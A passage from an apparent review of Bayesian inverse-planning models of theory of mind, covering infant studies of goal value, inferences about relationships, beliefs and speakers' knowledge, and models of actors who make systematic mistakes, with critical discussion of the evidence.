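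An infant who expects efficient action could still have no idea that some goals are worth more effort than others. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested this with 80 infants in three experiments. In the first, an animated character jumped over a low barrier to reach one target but turned back from a medium barrier. For a second target it jumped over the medium barrier but turned back from a high one. If jumping costs more as barriers get higher, the character's choices put the rewards in order:

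low cost < reward of first target < medium cost < reward of second target < high cost

The character then stood midway between the two targets with nothing in its way. If the infants had worked out which target it valued more, they should have expected it to choose the second one. In the other two experiments, the cost depended on the slope of a ramp in one and the width of a gap in the other.

| Source of the cost | Infants | Looking time, lower-value target chosen | Looking time, higher-value target chosen |
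|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a barrier | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Slope of a ramp | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Width of a gap | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

The character reached the two targets equally often, so the infants could not rely on counting approaches. The distance and speed of travel did not distinguish the targets on the ramps, and jumps over the gaps were all equally high. The infants therefore probably did not rely on any one visible feature of the movement. Liu and colleagues conclude that infants represent cost as an abstract quantity, something like effort. They compared several models on these results and those of earlier infant studies, and only the model with abstract variables for both cost and reward accounted for all the results.

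In this design, an infant could identify the preferred target without comparing different levels of effort. The character crossed the medium obstacle for one target but turned back from the same obstacle for the other, so remembering those two events would be enough. The infant would still be inferring what the character wanted, but not working out a value from the amount of effort.

The statistical evidence from each experiment is modest, with p-values between 0.015 and 0.019, and two of the three tests were one-tailed, meaning they looked for a difference in only one direction. The pooled result is much stronger (p < 0.001). Liu and colleagues predicted the direction of the difference in advance for the second and third experiments, but for the first they predicted only that looking times would differ.

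Longer looking by infants does not have a fixed meaning. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (2024) describes it as a sign of surprise or of a failed prediction, but infants may also look longer at something because it moves quickly or they like it. *Better Together* (2024), a study of how 14-month-olds understand cooperation, uses "expect" for what infants' looking times indicate and "prefer" only for the mental state that observers might attribute to the characters. An average difference in looking time can show that infants as a group distinguish two events and, with suitable controls, rule out some features they might be using to do so. It can't show what each infant concluded, or how much more valuable an infant thinks one target is than another. These infant experiments therefore test only the direction of an inference, whereas adults' ratings can test whether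 a model gets its size right.

Liu and colleagues left open whether infants count anything besides physical effort as a cost. *Dangerous Ground* (2022) reports that one-year-olds also count danger. The researchers varied how far a character would fall if it failed, though it never fell. The infants looked longer when the character took a more dangerous action than necessary, and they inferred how much it valued its goal from the danger it had faced.

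### Wanting one thing with another, or after another

So far, each reward belongs to a single outcome, but how much a person values one outcome often depends on others. A man who likes milk in his coffee may not want either one alone. If he wants to exercise and then bathe before work, doing them in the opposite order won't satisfy him. If he is thirsty, both water and soda are rewarding, but once he has drunk one, the other loses most of its appeal.

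*Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) represents desires as simple goals joined by "and", "or" and "then". Someone might want either coffee and milk or tea, and then a scone. The model lists every sequence of goals that would satisfy the desire, here three: tea then a scone, coffee then milk then a scone, or milk then coffee then a scone. The forward planner calculates the cost of each sequence and chooses among them by the softmax rule. When the model inverts the planner, its prior favours desires that take fewer words to express.

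An observer can infer from a person's route that the order of visits matters to them. Suppose a woman visits place A and then place C, when the opposite order would have been just as easy. If she wanted to visit both in any order, she had an even chance of starting with A, but if she wanted to visit A before C, she was certain to start with A. Her trip therefore doubles the odds that the order mattered to her, and the same trip on a second day doubles them again.

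Velez-Ginorio and colleagues showed 33 adults 19 pictures of an actor's movements among three places over one or two days. For each picture, participants rated three possible desires. The model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.92. As the model predicted, participants were more confident that the order of visits mattered when the actor repeated it. An alternative model also favoured desires with short descriptions, but it checked only whether the actions satisfied each desire, not how likely the desire was to produce them. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.80.

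The full model's advantage is not very secure, since the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.009 to 0.18. The researchers also chose the three desires that their model ranked as most likely in each trial, so participants could not favour an explanation that the model did not rank highly. The experiment supports the claim that people can judge structured desires in roughly this way, but it gives little evidence about which structures they would think of without prompting.

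### Helping and hindering

A person's reward can also depend on what happens to somebody else. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, modelled this by extending inverse planning to situations with several actors. In its simplest form, the idea adds one term to the utility function:

utility = own reward + w × other person's reward − own cost

The weight w is positive for a helper, negative for a hinderer, and zero for someone who is indifferent to the other person.

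Suppose a man can't open a box that contains something worth 5 units to him, and a passer-by could open it with 2 units of effort. If she has nothing else to gain, opening it makes sense only if 5w is greater than 2, where w is the weight she gives his welfare, so her help implies a weight above 0.4. If she walks past, her weight is probably below 0.4, but she may still have some goodwill towards him. If opening the box would take her only 0.5 units of effort, walking past would imply a weight below 0.1. If she spends 2 units of effort holding the lid shut, her weight must be below −0.4. The toddlers' lenience towards the less competent puppet fits this pattern.

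To apply the formula, an observer needs to know what the person being helped wants. Pushing a ball up a hill helps it only if it was trying to get up. The observer must also consider what the helper believes about that goal, because the helper can be mistaken. The model of the helper therefore contains a smaller model of the person being helped. Ullman and colleagues found that their version predicted people's judgements better than a simpler model based on perceptual cues. *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* (2025) points out that developmental researchers have mostly studied what children conclude from seeing someone help. It is much less clear how children recognise help.

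### How a relationship changes the cost of an action

A weight on somebody else's reward does not capture everything about a relationship. Colleagues may care a great deal about each other's success and still feel awkward drinking from the same cup. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, treat a relationship as part of the situation that people act in, much like a wall or a hill. In their model, the cost of an action is the physical effort plus the discomfort:

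discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk here means how much the action exposes two people to each other, for example through touch, shared saliva or private information. Intimacy runs from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the most intimate. Discomfort falls as intimacy rises and disappears at 1, and γ controls how it falls. The model treats the pair as a single planner with shared desires, and three fitted weights set the relative importance of reward, effort and discomfort.

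Their running example is two people at a food truck who might share a burrito. They can walk away, fetch a knife and cut the burrito, or take bites from the same end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the food is worth 2 units to them and fetching a nearby knife subtracts 0.5. Biting from the same end subtracts 4 units for a formal pair, because of the discomfort, and nothing for an intimate pair. With β at 1, the softmax rule gives biting a probability of 0.02 for the formal pair and 0.57 for the intimate pair. An onlooker who thought the two relationships equally likely, and then saw the pair bite from the same end, would give intimacy a probability of 0.96.

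If the cost of fetching the knife is 3 units instead, the formal pair also has a practical reason to bite, and the probability of intimacy falls to 0.90. If they are also very hungry, so that the food is worth 5, it falls to 0.79. The same bite is weaker evidence of intimacy when hunger or inconvenience could explain it. A cue-based observer who has learned only that sharing saliva indicates closeness would reach the same conclusion in all three cases.

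Chen and colleagues tested the model in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 adults in the United States. Participants read short stories about two people and rated what they believed before and after learning what the pair did. The pair either gave up some or all of what was on offer, made an effort to get it with less exposure, or accepted more exposure to avoid the effort. In some experiments, participants knew the relationship and inferred the desire, and in others they did the reverse. In four experiments, they also inferred the physical situation, such as whether a knife was nearby.

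| What participants inferred | Stories | Participants | Correlation with full model | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire, given the relationship | Food | 718 in two experiments | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| Relationship, given the desire | Food | 359 in two experiments | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Either one, given the other | Touch, space and privacy | 477 in two experiments | 0.988 | 0.996 |

Participants took sharing as stronger evidence of desire when the relationship was formal, because the pair had to put up with more discomfort. They took a refusal to share as stronger evidence of low desire when the relationship was intimate, because sharing would have caused the pair so little discomfort. They also inferred more intimacy from high-risk sharing when neither hunger nor inconvenience explained it, as in the burrito example.

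The researchers compared the full model with two versions that had parts removed. The standard inverse planning model, with reward and effort but no discomfort, correctly predicted that people infer more desire from more effort. But its predictions hardly changed with the relationship, and it could not infer a relationship from an action. A model with discomfort alone, which is close to a cue-based account, predicted that people infer more intimacy from riskier sharing. It could not predict that this inference weakens when the pair are hungry or the alternative is inconvenient.

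The correlations of 0.99 need careful interpretation because they compare averages over all 16 stories in a set, so differences between individual stories largely cancel out. Large, unsurprising differences, such as people inferring more desire from eating than from walking away, can also account for much of an overall correlation. The lesioned models are more informative, but the standard model was bound to fail on relationships because it has no term for them. Its failure shows that people use information about relationships, but not that they use this particular formula. The failure of the model with discomfort alone is better evidence for inverse planning, because that model represents intimacy and still makes the wrong predictions when other causes compete with it.

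The most demanding test was whether the model could predict judgements about new kinds of behaviour. The researchers fitted the utility weights to the four food experiments, then applied them unchanged to stories about acts such as sharing a hairbrush, sleeping under one blanket or comparing salaries. They refitted only the parameters for how observers respond to evidence and give ratings. The predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.977, compared with 0.988 when the weights were fitted to the new stories. A model that only described reactions to saliva would probably not have predicted these judgements so well.

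### Listing what people could have done instead

An action is informative only in comparison with what the actor could have done instead. In a maze, the alternatives are the other squares the actor could step to, but a story about a burrito doesn't come with a list of alternatives. Chen and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, to suggest other things the two people in the story might have done, usually between two and four. In a separate step, the language model rated each action from 0 to 6 for how well it achieved the goal, how much effort it took and how much it exposed the two people to each other. The inverse planning model then did the inference. Other researchers also use language models to supply parts of mindreading models, often aiming to build AI systems that people can interpret.

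The transfer result depends on the language model as well as the planner. The food experiments supplied the relative weights of reward, effort and discomfort, while the language model supplied the information that comparing salaries is more exposing than discussing the weather. The combination predicts people well, but the planner alone could not identify which actions are awkward.

However, the language model did not produce the main effect by itself. It was given the relationship in each story when it listed the alternatives, so differences between its lists could have revealed the answer. But the lesioned models used the same lists and ratings, and the standard model's predictions still barely varied with the relationship. The researchers also revised the model after seeing where the original went wrong. When an observed action was surprising, the revised model gave more weight to alternatives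 relevant to the question. They applied this change to judgements about relationships and physical situations but not to those about desire, and the reported correlations include it.

Chen and colleagues used the language model's lists of alternatives in all their models, so they did not compare these lists with the alternatives people think of. They also expect the language model's ratings to reflect the culture of its training data. In some places, people share a dish or tell new acquaintances their salary without awkwardness, and a model of observers there would need different ratings of risk.

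### Who extends the utility function

Each of these models fits human judgements because researchers chose what to put in its utility function. Chen and colleagues added discomfort after anthropologists and psychologists had spent decades documenting how people in different relationships touch, eat together and confide in each other. However many ratings it was given, the standard model could only have adjusted its weights on reward and effort, because it had no way to add a new term. Researchers also had to supply danger, desires joined by "then", and the weight on another person's reward.

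A utility function that researchers can extend whenever it fails also risks explaining too much. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so a researcher could invent a reward that makes almost any puzzling action sensible. If someone walks past both the orange and the apple and goes home hungry, the researcher could say she values hunger. The default assumption that outcomes are rewarding and actions are costly and priors based on what most people want both limit this freedom. Tests on new material limit it further. If an extra term fitted to judgements about burritos also predicts judgements about blankets and salaries, it does more than redescribe the burrito data.

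Even with discomfort included, the model covers only one aspect of relationships. Because it treats a pair as a single planner, it cannot represent one person reluctantly going along with the other. Chen and colleagues suggest that differences in rank may affect who is expected to give first and whether people take turns. Roles such as doctor and patient may require a different kind of reasoning, based more on obligations than on closeness.

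## Inferring beliefs and perceptions together with desires

Most of the models described so far assume that the actor knows its surroundings. BToM drops this assumption, so it can explain a route that looks wasteful in terms of what the actor could see and what it believed at the time.

Baker and colleagues introduce this joint inference with an example. A student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. Three trucks sometimes visit the university campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student can see the Korean truck in the nearer spot, but a building blocks his view of the farther spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the farther spot, then turns back and goes to the Korean truck.

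People who watched this inferred that he liked Mexican food best and had wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. He passed the Korean truck, so he was probably hoping for something better, and it wasn't the Lebanese truck, because he turned away from that too. That leaves the Mexican truck, which never appears in the scene. The maze models could not produce this inference, because their goals are places on the map.

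### From the situation to the action

In BToM's POMDP, the situation determines what the student sees, what he sees changes his beliefs, and his new beliefs combine with his desires to produce an action.

The model assumes that he sees everything in a direct line from where he stands. His belief consists of a probability for each thing that the far spot might contain, and he updates it by Bayes' rule:

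new belief in a possibility ∝ P(what he sees | that possibility) × old belief in it

Suppose he sets out assigning a probability of 0.6 to the Mexican truck, 0.3 to the Lebanese truck and 0.1 to an empty spot. While the building blocks his view, what he sees is equally likely in all three cases, so his belief stays the same. When he comes round the corner and sees the Lebanese truck, its probability rises to 1 and the others fall to 0. The model represents his desires as a utility for each truck. Each step subtracts a small amount of utility, and he chooses his actions by the softmax rule, as in the mazes.

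The observer then inverts the whole chain. For a single action, the formula is

P(old belief, new belief, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝
P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

A percept is what the actor sees at a given moment. The four terms after the proportion sign describe how the student plans, how he updates his belief, what he can see from where he is, and what the observer thought likely beforehand. For a longer path, the model repeats the calculation at every step and holds the student's desires constant. An observer can therefore infer his beliefs forwards from what he could see, or backwards from what he did.

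The formula has no separate term for curiosity, so the student looks behind the building only because looking might lead to a better lunch. Baker and colleagues point out that if the wall had a window closer to him than the corner, BToM would sometimes predict that he goes to the window first, although he can't climb through it. People might say his immediate goal was to find out which truck was there, but BToM predicts the behaviour without explicitly representing that goal.

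### How beliefs and desires constrain each other

The same action can come from a strong desire and a weak belief, or the reverse. In an earlier paper on BToM (2011), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum give the example of Harold, who walks to the library and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost certain it was closed but needed a book so badly that he went anyway. The second explanation is more plausible at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday.

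The student faces a similar choice. Suppose that he doesn't like Lebanese food, and that going to look costs him 10 units more than going straight to the Korean truck, whatever he finds. Looking is then worthwhile if

P(Mexican truck is there) × (value of Mexican − value of Korean) > 10

If he thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the Mexican truck is there, he must value it at least 20 units more than the Korean one. If he thinks the chance is only 0.1, he must value it at least 100 units more. *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences* (Richardson, Baker and colleagues, 2012) compares the observer's problem to solving one equation with two unknowns.

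A simplified version shows what an observer can still learn. Suppose there are only two questions, whether the student likes Mexican food best and whether he expects the Mexican truck to be behind the building. Each of the four combinations has a prior probability of 0.25. If he both likes Mexican food best and expects the truck, he goes to look with a probability of 0.9. In the other three cases, the probability is 0.1. Once he goes to look, the probabilities become:

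| | Expects the Mexican truck | Doesn't expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Likes Mexican food best | 0.75 | 0.083 |
| Likes something else best | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The top left figure is 0.225 (0.25 × 0.9) divided by 0.3, the total for all four cells. The top row adds up to 0.83, which is the probability that he likes Mexican food best.

Suppose the observer then learns that the student didn't expect the Mexican truck, because a friend had told him it wasn't coming. Only the right-hand column is left, and the probability that he likes Mexican food best falls from 0.83 to 0.5, where it started. If the observer learns instead that he did expect the truck, the probability rises to 0.9. Before the student moved, the observer could have learned nothing about his tastes from his beliefs. The two became linked because each helps explain the same action. An observer who remembered only the separate probabilities,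 0.83 that he likes Mexican food best and 0.83 that he expected the truck, would not know how to revise one after learning about the other.

### How well BToM predicts people's judgements

The first experiment in the 2017 study used scenes like the one with the food trucks. Baker and colleagues varied the shape of the building, the starting point, the path and whether the far spot contained a truck. In some scenes, the animation stopped as soon as the student could see the far spot. The 16 participants, from MIT's subject pool, rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot before he set out.

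In the second experiment, participants inferred the locations of three food carts from the way someone searched for them. The table gives the cross-validated correlations from both experiments.

| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Lesioned: actor knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Lesioned: actions cost nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
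| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The first lesioned model, like the earlier MDP models, was bound to fail on beliefs, so its lower score on desires is more informative. If the student already knew where the trucks were, walking round the building and back could only be a mistake and would reveal no wish for a truck that wasn't there. Observers therefore need to consider beliefs even when asked only about desires.

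Leaving the effort of walking out of the model has a similar effect. The student might then as well look behind the building, so his doing so reveals little about what he hoped to find. In the 2011 paper, Baker and his co-authors also tested a model in which the student starts with a belief but never updates it. This model could in principle attribute a false belief, but its correlations were only 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs, against 0.90 and 0.76 for BToM. To explain why the student changed direction, it had to give him very implausible initial beliefs.

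The motion heuristic, the study's cue-based model, predicted belief ratings as well as BToM did, so those ratings alone don't favour BToM. However, most of the heuristic's predictions fell into two tight clusters, which suggests that it captured only one broad difference between scenes. It did worst on desires, where a student can end up at one truck while preferring another.

People's ratings of beliefs also varied more than their ratings of desires. The 2011 paper suggests this is because movement is often direct evidence of what someone wants, but there is no equally direct evidence of what they believe. When a woman reaches for a glass, an onlooker can see that she wants to drink, but not what she thinks is in it.

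### Where the fit comes from

The correlation of 0.91 for desires makes the experiment look like a finer test of the model than it was. The 73 scenes fall into seven types, such as "checks the far spot, sees a truck there and returns", and people's ratings of desires hardly varied within a type. After Baker and colleagues controlled for type, BToM's predictions for individual scenes had almost no correlation with those ratings (partial r = 0.07). Because people rated three trucks in each scene, the evidence about desires is closer to 21 data points (three per type) than to the 219 used in the correlation.

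This is partly what BToM predicts, since its predictions for beliefs varied three times as much within types as its predictions for desires. It also had some success in predicting the finer differences in beliefs, with a partial correlation of 0.28. But the experiment cannot establish that people adjust their judgements about desires to small changes in distance.

The differences between types are better evidence. When the student checked the far spot and turned back, participants could tell whether he had wanted Mexican or Lebanese food if he had found the Lebanese truck there, but not if the spot was empty. His movements can be identical in the two cases, so a rule based only on movement would miss the difference. When he went straight to the Korean truck without looking, participants' judgements did not depend on whether there was a truck in the far spot, because he never saw it. BToM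 predicted both results without special provision for either.

The researchers also dropped five of the original 78 scenes because no combination of beliefs and desires in the model could make the student's path rational. In these scenes, he took a longer route than he needed to check the far spot. Dropping so few scenes probably had little effect on the overall correlation, but these scenes test the assumption of rationality most directly. In the 2011 analysis, they accounted for most of the largest gaps between the model and the participants. Someone watching the student take the longer route might explain it as a mistake, a habit or a liking for the walk, but BToM can explain it only as a mistake.

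Both papers describe 78 scenes and 17 participants, one of whom the researchers excluded, so they probably analyse the same data. The close agreement between their results is therefore not a replication. The 2011 paper left out the 24 scenes that stopped partway, because many participants seemed to find them confusing, but the 2017 paper included them.

A further limit is that the student's beliefs concern only what is in one parking spot. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* describes BToM as successful at least in constrained settings with few possible beliefs and desires. It adds that observers may reach different conclusions because they think differently about what the actor's mind is like. BToM gives every observer the same model of the actor, so it cannot explain these differences.

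### Learning about the world from someone else's search

An observer who can infer what someone has seen can learn about the world from that person's behaviour. Suppose the observer can't see behind the building, and the student goes round it and doesn't come back. The observer can infer that there is a truck there and that the student prefers it to the Korean truck.

The second experiment tested this with 176 people in the United States. Each picture showed the path of someone looking for lunch among three carts, in the north, west and east. Baker and colleagues told participants that he preferred Afghani food to Burmese, and Burmese to Colombian, and that he would search until he found the best cart that was open. The Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. Participants could not see any of the carts, and rated how likely each of the six possible arrangements was.

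In one picture, he saw the north cart first, went to look at the west one, and then returned to the north cart. Participants strongly favoured the arrangement with the Burmese cart in the north, the Afghani in the west and the Colombian in the east. He left the north cart at first, so it wasn't an open Afghani cart, and he wouldn't have returned to a closed one. He also stopped searching without looking in the east, so he must have known that he had already seen the Afghani cart, which was in the west and closed. If the north cart had been Colombian, he would have had reason to check the east for Burmese food.

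BToM gets this result by computing

P(arrangement | path) ∝ P(arrangement) × P(path | arrangement)

where the last term averages over what he might have believed at the start and which carts were open. Because participants knew his preferences and how he searched, they could have treated the task as a logic puzzle. But their ratings also matched BToM where logic did not settle the answer. When he looked at all three carts before returning to the west one, several arrangements were possible, and both the participants and the model were less certain.

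Watching someone takes time, so an observer also has to decide whether watching is worthwhile. In the experiment in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, participants played a treasure hunt in which one of several wizards held an amulet they might need. Another player knew which wizard had it but might be looking for a different treasure. On each turn, participants could either watch the other player take a step or take one themselves, which required more effort. The model simulates what the other player would do under each possible goal and belief. It continues to watch only if the information is likely to save more effort than watching requires.

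The number of steps people watched correlated with the model's predictions at 0.83, about as well as one half of the participants predicted the other (0.80). On one map, people watched for 2.9 steps on average. When the researchers added two more wizards, so that it took longer to see which one the other player was heading for, the average rose to 7. On another map, people stopped watching after about four steps, when it became clear that the other player was going somewhere that would not help them. A version of the model that did not infer the player's goal would have kept watching.

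### When children make the joint inference

The 2017 study tested only adults. Richardson and colleagues had earlier made a children's version of the food-truck scene, in which a hungry bunny knocks three fruits out of a tree. One stays in view, one rolls behind a wall and the third rolls off the platform. In the most revealing of the three films, the bunny passes the visible fruit, looks behind the wall, then turns back and takes the visible one. If the bunny was looking for something better, its favourite must be the one that rolled off the platform.

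The final sample included 103 children aged three to six, each of whom saw one of the films. Older children were more likely to say that the missing fruit was the bunny's favourite (p = 0.029). Younger children found it hard to ignore the fruit that the bunny had taken. Answers did not differ significantly with age when the bunny kept the fruit it found behind the wall, which involved no false belief or missing object.

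The younger children's answers resemble those of a lesioned model in which the bunny knows where everything is. *A Bayesian Framework for False Belief Reasoning in Children* describes an earlier proposal by Goodman and colleagues that explains such a change as a rational choice between two models. In the simpler model, people's beliefs match reality, and in the more complex one, beliefs also depend on what people have seen. A child should switch once the evidence makes the more complex model more probable. The film study fits this idea, but it can't establish when the switch happens. Its task also requires children to remember the missing fruit, and the researchers excluded 28 other children who failed memory or control questions.

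### Judging statements about what someone believes

Participants in these experiments rated a short list of possible beliefs, but people usually talk about beliefs in sentences. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) extends inverse planning to statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1". A language model translates the sentence into a logical formula. The inverse planning model then computes the probability of each combination of goals and beliefs that could explain the player's actions, and adds up the probabilities of those in which the formula is true.

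The researchers tested the model with 100 people who watched a player look for one of four gems. Some of the gems were behind locked doors, and the keys were inside closed boxes. If the player needed a blue key but walked past box 1, participants concluded that the player didn't believe there was a blue key in it. The model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.92 for statements about beliefs and 0.93 for goals. A version that assumed the player always moves closer to the gem, without fetching keys first, reached only 0.04 and 0.17.

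People departed from strict Bayesian inference in one respect. Suppose a key is equally likely to be in any of three boxes, and the player knows which one. Before the player moves, "The player believes that the key is in box 1 or box 2" has a probability of 0.67, because it is true in two of the three cases. Participants tended to ignore this head start and rated a statement highly only if the player's actions supported it. The best fit came from

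rating = P(actions | statement true) / (P(actions | statement true) + P(actions | statement false))

which gives 0.5 when there is no evidence. Using ordinary posterior probabilities lowered the correlation to 0.86. This suggests that when people rate a statement about someone's beliefs, they report how strongly the evidence favours it, which is not quite the same as how probable it is.

This first model assumed that the player knew where all the keys were, so it could not represent false or uncertain beliefs. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*. They had participants write descriptions of what a player believed, and asked two other groups, 198 people in all, to rate a selection of them. In the new model, "believes" requires the player to give a possibility a probability of at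 least 0.75, while the minimum is 0.2 for "might" and 0.95 for "must".

In one scene, the player walks away from box 3 to look in box 2. Participants and the model both assigned a fairly high probability to the player believing that box 3 was empty. When the player found box 2 empty and came back towards box 3, both lowered the probability that the player still believed this. They also lowered the probability that the player had believed it at the start, but by less. The player might have been sure that box 3 was empty and then changed their mind, or might only have thought box 2 more promising.

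Across all the statements, the new model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, compared with 0.10 for the version that assumed the player knew everything. That version's success in the earlier study depended on a task in which the player was never wrong or unsure. Ying and colleagues fitted the thresholds to the same ratings that they used to measure the correlation, which somewhat favours the new model, but it still did better than the lesioned versions when they deliberately chose unfavourable settings for it.

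The model captures what people mean by "knows" less well. It counts any true belief as knowledge, but people also seem to care whether the player had a good reason for the belief. Under the model, a player who guesses the right box and is certain of it would count as knowing where the key is.

### Inferring what a speaker knows

What people say also reveals what they believe, even when they aren't talking about beliefs. If there are two cups on a table and someone asks for "the cup", they probably haven't noticed one of them. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez (2021), in *Quantitative mental state attributions in language understanding*, treat choosing words as an action like any other. Speakers try to say enough to identify an object without using more words than they need, although they often add an unnecessary adjective. The listener infers which object a speaker means and which objects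 the speaker can see:

P(object, belief | words) ∝ P(words | object, belief) × P(object | belief) × P(belief)

Suppose a speaker can see all but one of four shapes: a blue triangle, a yellow triangle, a circle and a star. The chance that the hidden shape is a triangle is 0.5. The speaker then says "the triangle". Assume speakers are equally likely to mean any shape they can see, leave out a necessary colour 5 per cent of the time, and add an unnecessary colour half the time. If one triangle is hidden, the chance of hearing these words is 1/3 × 0.5, or 0.167. If both are visible, it is 2/3 × 0.05, or 0.033. The chance that a triangle is hidden therefore rises to 0.83.

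In the first experiment, 60 people saw pairs of displays like this one and judged which shapes the speaker meant and which position the speaker couldn't see. Their judgements about the hidden position correlated with the model at 0.95. A simpler model, which assumed only that speakers mention things they can see, reached 0.56. Both models identified the intended shapes almost perfectly (0.99), so listeners can often understand a request without working out what the speaker knows.

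Individual participants varied a good deal around the averages. Their judgments of hidden positions had an average correlation of 0.59 with the full model and 0.35 with the simpler model.

Listeners also adjusted to the speaker. In a second experiment, when a speaker who had used no unnecessary size words mentioned a shape's size, participants inferred that the speaker could see another shape of the same kind but a different size. They made this inference less readily when the speaker had been using unnecessary size words. In a third experiment, the correlation was 0.95 for photographs of everyday objects, including cases where the clue was the choice of noun, such as "carnation" instead of "flower".

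In these experiments, participants knew that the speaker couldn't see everything, answered direct questions about it and could take as long as they liked. People are often less careful when they have to act on a request. In earlier studies that Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez describe, listeners knew that a speaker could see only the two larger of three balls. When the speaker asked for "the small ball", they often looked first at the smallest one, which the speaker couldn't see, and sometimes reached for it.

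## Allowing for mistakes, habits and biases

The softmax rule treats every error as a random slip. Slips become rarer as the loss in value grows, and one slip does not make the same slip more likely next time. If one option is worth 1 unit more than another and β is 1, an actor picks the worse option 27 per cent of the time. If the gap is 5 units, this falls to 0.7 per cent. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), one of many models that use the rule, describes the rule as able to account for non-systematic departures from the best action.

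People's errors are often systematic. They make serious mistakes, such as locking themselves out of their homes, and they repeat the same mistake day after day. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose an observer initially thinks this person is equally likely to value smoking 1 unit more or 1 unit less than not smoking. With β at 1, each day of smoking multiplies the odds that the person prefers it by about 2.7, so after ten days the odds are about 22,000 to 1. A lower β only slows this down, because random errors would not keep favouring smoking. Several groups have therefore kept Bayes' rule but replaced the forward planner.

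### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues gave the actor two weaknesses. It can have false beliefs, as in BToM, and its preferences can change as a reward gets closer. They represent the second weakness by hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a future reward by

1 / (1 + k × delay)

where k sets how steeply the actor discounts the future. Someone who discounts in this way may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind.

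In the researchers' main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, but her route passes a doughnut shop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the café is worth 10 units to her and the shop 5, that k is 1, and that the shop is four minutes away and the café six. At the start, the café's discounted value is 10/7, or 1.43, and the shop's is 5/5, or 1, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the café is two minutes away and its discounted value is 3.3, while a doughnut is worth the full 5, so she goes in.

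Alice is what economists call naive, because she does not foresee her change of mind. Beth has the same preferences but foresees that she would change her mind too, so she takes an eight-minute route that avoids the shop. At the start, the café is worth only 1.11 to her by this route, but this is still better than the 1 she would get from ending up with a doughnut.

Neither walk is efficient for a planner who does not discount. The map has a second branch of the doughnut shop nearer the start, so Alice's route is too long whichever food she prefers. Allowing for discounting matters most when the actor is observed over several days. Evans and colleagues considered an actor who eats doughnuts on two days and takes Beth's long route to the café on a third. A model without discounting infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the third day as noise. Their model, which includes discounting,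 gives a probability of 0.59 that the actor prefers the café.

Of 50 people who saw the same three days, 54 per cent thought the actor preferred the café. That is indistinguishable from an even split in a sample this small, but it does suggest that many of them weren't just counting meals. People's explanations are better evidence. In another experiment, 120 people learned that the actor knew the area and saw it go to the café on two earlier trips. They then rated four explanations of either Alice's or Beth's walk, and rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest.

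Another 71 people, who saw no earlier trips and could not assume that the actor knew the area, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. One wrote that the man didn't know there was a closer doughnut shop. The model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains the walk only if the values fall in a narrow range. With the numbers above, Alice ends up in the doughnut shop only if the café is worth between 7 and 15 units.

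### Planning a few steps ahead

Other failures happen because the actor has not thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an actor that searches for a plan until it uses up a limited search budget, carries out the partial plan, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The budget varies at random, and moderate budgets are the most common. A rough estimate of the remaining distance guides the search, but the actor does not always explore the most promising option first. The paper's method of inverting this planner is called sequential inverse plan search.

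They tested it in a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors. Each key can be used only once. A short-sighted actor may use its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem it wants, then find a second door it can't open. A softmax planner that has worked out the whole maze would almost never do this, because opening the first door puts the gem out of reach. An observer who assumes the actor plans this way will therefore take the mistake as evidence that it wants something else. If the observer expects limited planning, the same mistake is evidence that the actor wants the gem behind the doors, since a short-sighted actor who wanted it might well use its key too soon.

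In a pilot study, eight people judged the actor's goal on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited planner's predictions and at 0.51 with the softmax planner's. On one path, the actor turned back to fetch a second key, and people concluded that it wanted the gem that required both keys. The softmax model still favoured a different gem, because the softmax rule makes an actor quite likely to undo its own steps.

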